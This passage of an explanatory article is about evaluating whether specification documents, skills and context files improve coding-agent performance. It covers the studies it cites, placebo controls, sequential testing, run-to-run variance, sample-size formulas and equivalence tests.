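*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) shows that a short specification can be enough. A language model wrote a 926-word description of a simple coding agent, covering its commands, error handling and tool-calling loop. Monperrus gave this description to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and asked it to implement the agent in a single Python file. The resulting agent worked without manual edits. When given the same specification and instruction, it produced another working version of itself.

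He concludes that the specification is the lasting product, and that developers can discard the code and regenerate it at any time. The demonstration does show that a page or two of prose can be enough for a current model to build a complete, useful program.

Monperrus's experiment doesn't show how much the 926-word description contributed, because it didn't include a shorter description or a simple request for a coding agent. Coding agents are a familiar kind of program with many public examples, so the model may have needed little of the detail. A program that applies a company's billing rules would depend far more on the written description.

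The second step adds less evidence than it seems to. Its success shows that the generated agent's tool loop works, but the agent relies on an outside language model to write code. Monperrus checked both versions by hand against the specification and reports no hidden tests or repeated trials, so there is no pass rate.

Two programs can also satisfy the same specification but differ in anything it leaves open. If users come to depend on one of those details, regenerating the code could break their work even though the new code meets the specification. Monperrus recommends finding such gaps by giving a specification to two engineers or two independent models and comparing the results. He also notes that older and smaller models fail at the task, and that it is not yet known whether the approach works for specifications of 10,000 words or more.

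## How can one tell whether a document helps?

The most direct test is to give an agent the same tasks with and without the document and compare the results. Small comparisons can easily mislead because an agent often gets different results when it repeats a task. Detecting a gain of only a few percentage points in the pass rate can take thousands of runs.

### A fair comparison

A sound experiment has five parts:

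1. **Tasks with hidden tests.** The tasks should resemble the work the document is meant for, and nobody should have used them to write it.
2. **Three versions of the prompt.** The agent attempts every task with the document, without it, and with an irrelevant text of the same length.
3. **Repeated runs.** The agent attempts each task several times per version, with all versions running over the same period.
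4. **Separate records.** The researchers record correctness, adherence and cost.
5. **A fixed plan.** They decide how many runs to make before they see any results.

Comparing results task by task removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how much this helps on the 164 exercises of HumanEval. If researchers compare only overall scores, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models exercise by exercise lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers per exercise as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

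The runs without the document have to be fresh, since a company can change a hosted model at any time. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) simulated tests that compared new runs using useless skills with an outdated baseline. The useless skills passed 65–99% of the time, regardless of the statistical rule used.

Researchers can use irrelevant text as a placebo, as Yang and Fan did in their study of web development. In Chettupalli and Dingari's experiments with real models, one placebo raised the pass rate enough to meet their criterion for a helpful skill. Without a placebo for comparison, researchers would credit such a gain to a skill's advice.

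Researchers should also record whether the agent read the document. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, describes a tool that tests skills and rules for Claude Code and keeps this record. In 198 attempts, skills were listed on every turn, but the agent never opened them. The pass rate alone would have made their advice look useless. If an agent reads and follows a document but passes no more tasks than it does without it, stronger wording won't help.

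The fixed plan matters because repeated checking produces false successes. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, an ordinary significance test, repeated after every task until it came out positive, accepted useless skills 20–34.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They recommend a test that works like a series of bets. Researchers start with one unit of imaginary money and bet part of it on the next task going better with the skill. If the skill is useless, the money isn't expected to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Researchers can therefore check after every task and accept the skill once the money reaches 20 units.

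Even this test can pass a useless skill if its author keeps rewriting and resubmitting it. In simulations, a useless skill submitted 20 times passed at least once 42.4% of the time. A developer who keeps rewording an AGENTS.md until the results improve runs the same risk of accepting a useless document.

### How much identical runs vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent setups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A setup's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though nothing changed between runs. The variation persisted at temperature 0.

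Small differences early in a run can decide the outcome. In one task, an agent had to add a method to a class in Django. Two runs began with the same 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

Newer models' results still vary between runs, some more than others. *EvoWeb* (2026) repeated an evaluation on 32 web applications three times. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5, but about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

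A developer who tries a document a few times on one task has even less evidence. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each pairing of agent and model. When they compared pairings using only three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28–44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The study compared agents, not documents, but a document's effect would be no easier to detect if it were small.

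### Tasks that cannot show a difference

A document can't raise the pass rate on a task that the agent already solves every time (a ceiling effect). Nor is there a difference to measure on a task so hard that the agent fails it with or without the document (a floor effect). Most of the information comes from borderline tasks, which the agent solves in some attempts but not others. If 20 of 100 tasks are borderline and a document raises the pass rate on them from 50% to 70%, the overall pass rate rises by only four points.

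Khatri found that whether a task is borderline depends on the agent. Of the 15 tasks that both of his agents attempted, six were borderline for one agent but not the other. On one task, Claude Code succeeded in four of nine attempts, while Codex never succeeded. On another, Claude Code succeeded every time, while Codex succeeded in six of nine attempts. Tasks that were hard for one agent tended to be hard for the other (correlation 0.75), but a set of borderline tasks chosen for one agent may show little about another.

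He suggests this could explain why Lulla et al. and Gloaguen et al. reached different conclusions. Only Gloaguen et al. measured correctness, but sound studies of correctness could still disagree if their borderline tasks differed.

Floor effects can also hide harm, so a test for harm needs tasks that the agent usually solves. Giampieri deliberately gave Cortex three harmful rules, but Cortex tested them on tasks that the agent mostly failed even without them. It reached no verdict on any of the rules, even though one made the agent fail a task that it had passed without the rule.

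### How many tasks are enough?

Khatri simulated experiments like his own to see how often they would detect a true effect. With 17 tasks and three attempts per condition, an experiment would detect a true 30-point effect only 57% of the time. To detect a 10-point effect 80% of the time, he would need about 120 to 200 tasks.

Many documents probably have smaller effects. The invented document in the background section rescued 4.5% of tasks and spoiled 2%, for a net gain of 2.5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed in a paired comparison. If each task always has the same result under the same conditions, it becomes

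n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − d²) / d²

Here b is the share of tasks that change from fail to pass, c is the share that change from pass to fail, and d is the difference between them. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For the invented document,

n = 7.84 × (0.045 + 0.02 − 0.025²) / 0.025² ≈ 810 tasks

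A net gain of 2.5 percentage points is harder to detect when the document also causes failures on some tasks the model would otherwise have solved. If it caused no such failures, an experiment would need only about 310 tasks to detect the gain.

Random variation between runs raises these numbers. Let D be the share of tasks on which two identical runs disagree, and K the number of runs per task in each condition. If both conditions are equally random, Miller's full formula adds D/K inside the brackets:

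n = 7.84 × (b + c − d² + D/K) / d²

The results of Bjarnason and colleagues imply that two runs of their best-scoring model in one harness would disagree on about 11–14% of tasks. With D at 12% and the same lasting gains and losses from the document, the experiment needs:

| Runs per task in each condition | Tasks | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 7,900 |
| 10 | 960 | 19,200 |

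Even the 4,600 runs would cost more than $5,000 at the prices Gloaguen and colleagues recorded for Claude Code. Few teams would pay that to check for a gain of 2.5 points.

The table also shows that adding tasks is more efficient than adding repeats, as Khatri advises. But he goes too far in saying that repeats barely help. In his own simulation with 17 tasks, going from three to ten repeats raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. Wang found that, in paired comparisons, random variation in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of tasks. So repeats are useful to a team with few suitable tasks, but they can't show whether the result would hold for other tasks.

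Large effects are much easier to detect than small ones. Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that their betting test would need 56 tasks to confirm a typical helpful skill from SkillsBench, but the published results contain only 18 paired comparisons per skill.

### What a non-significant result means

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a document has no effect. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, the effect may be negligible, or it may be important but undetected because the measurements were too few or too variable.

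An equivalence test can separate these possibilities. Before the experiment, the researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter to them. They then test whether the data rule out a gain that large and a loss that large. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends this procedure, which is known as two one-sided tests. At the usual 5% level, it amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, lies entirely inside the chosen limits. Suppose that a team cares only about changes of at least three points:

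| 90% interval for the change in pass rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2 to +2 points | Any effect is too small to matter |
| +1 to +2 points | The document helps, but too little to matter |
| −1 to +6 points | Undecided |
| +4 to +9 points | The document helps enough to matter |

The developers' context files in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues fall in the undecided row because the data are consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of several points.

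Khatri reports that context files changed the pass rate by less than 10 percentage points for Claude Code and less than 15 for Codex. These limits are too wide to show that the files don't matter, since many teams would welcome a nine-point gain. They are also hard to reconcile with his simulation, in which the experiment often missed a 30-point effect. The limits are probably too narrow because he calculated them by resampling 15 or 17 tasks, most of which had the same result in every run. He calls the limits descriptive and acknowledges that the experiment was too small for a proper equivalence test.

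### An average can hide opposite effects

An equivalence test on an average could still miss that a document helps one agent and harms another. Yang and Fan tested a database skill on one web project with four models. Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate rose by 33 points, GPT-5.1's fell by 2, and DeepSeek's and Qwen's each fell by 22. The average is a loss of about three points, which would mislead anyone using Sonnet.

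Across all 117 pairs of skill and project, a skill's effect on one model was almost uncorrelated with its effect on another (correlations between −0.08 and +0.12). In 74% of the pairs, the skill helped at least one model and hurt at least one other.

Some of this disagreement must be noise. Each result came from only three repeats, and random errors push correlations toward zero even when the true effects are similar. One could split one model's repeats into two sets and check whether the same skills help in both. If they don't, we can't conclude from these data that models differ. Until someone settles this, it is safest to test a document with the model that will use it.

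### Will the result hold elsewhere?

The result of a sound study may not hold for another team's project. Benchmark tasks often have clearer descriptions than everyday requests, which leaves less for a document to add. The model may also have learned about a popular project during training, but not about a private one.

To check whether training data had affected their results, Gloaguen and colleagues compared tasks from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. They found no consistent difference, which makes it less likely that the models had memorised solutions. However, a model's training data can include a project's older code and conventions even if it doesn't include the solution to a new task.

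The number of documents matters as well as the number of tasks. The 138 tasks with developers' context files came from only 12 projects, so they tested 12 sets of instructions. A thousand more tasks from the same projects would allow a more precise measurement of those files' effect, but would show little about files from other projects. Tasks from one project also tend to succeed or fail together. Using an example from a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping can make the estimated uncertainty more than three times as large.

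Improvements can also shrink when the data change. In the flight-delay study, agents checked their improvements on flights from 2006. On flights from 2007, the finished programs kept only a third of their gain over the original. A team that repeatedly edits a document to do well on the same tasks could see a similar drop on new ones.

A document's measured benefit can also change when the model changes. Giampieri used Cortex to write rules and skills for a small project with conventions that Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke. On new tasks that tested these conventions, one set of rules and skills raised Haiku's pass rate by 66.7 points. With Claude Sonnet 5, which already followed most of the conventions, the same texts added only 5.6 points, a gain that could be due to chance. In a retest with Sonnet, two of the four texts were marked as removable. Giampieri recommends retesting every month and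 after every change of model.
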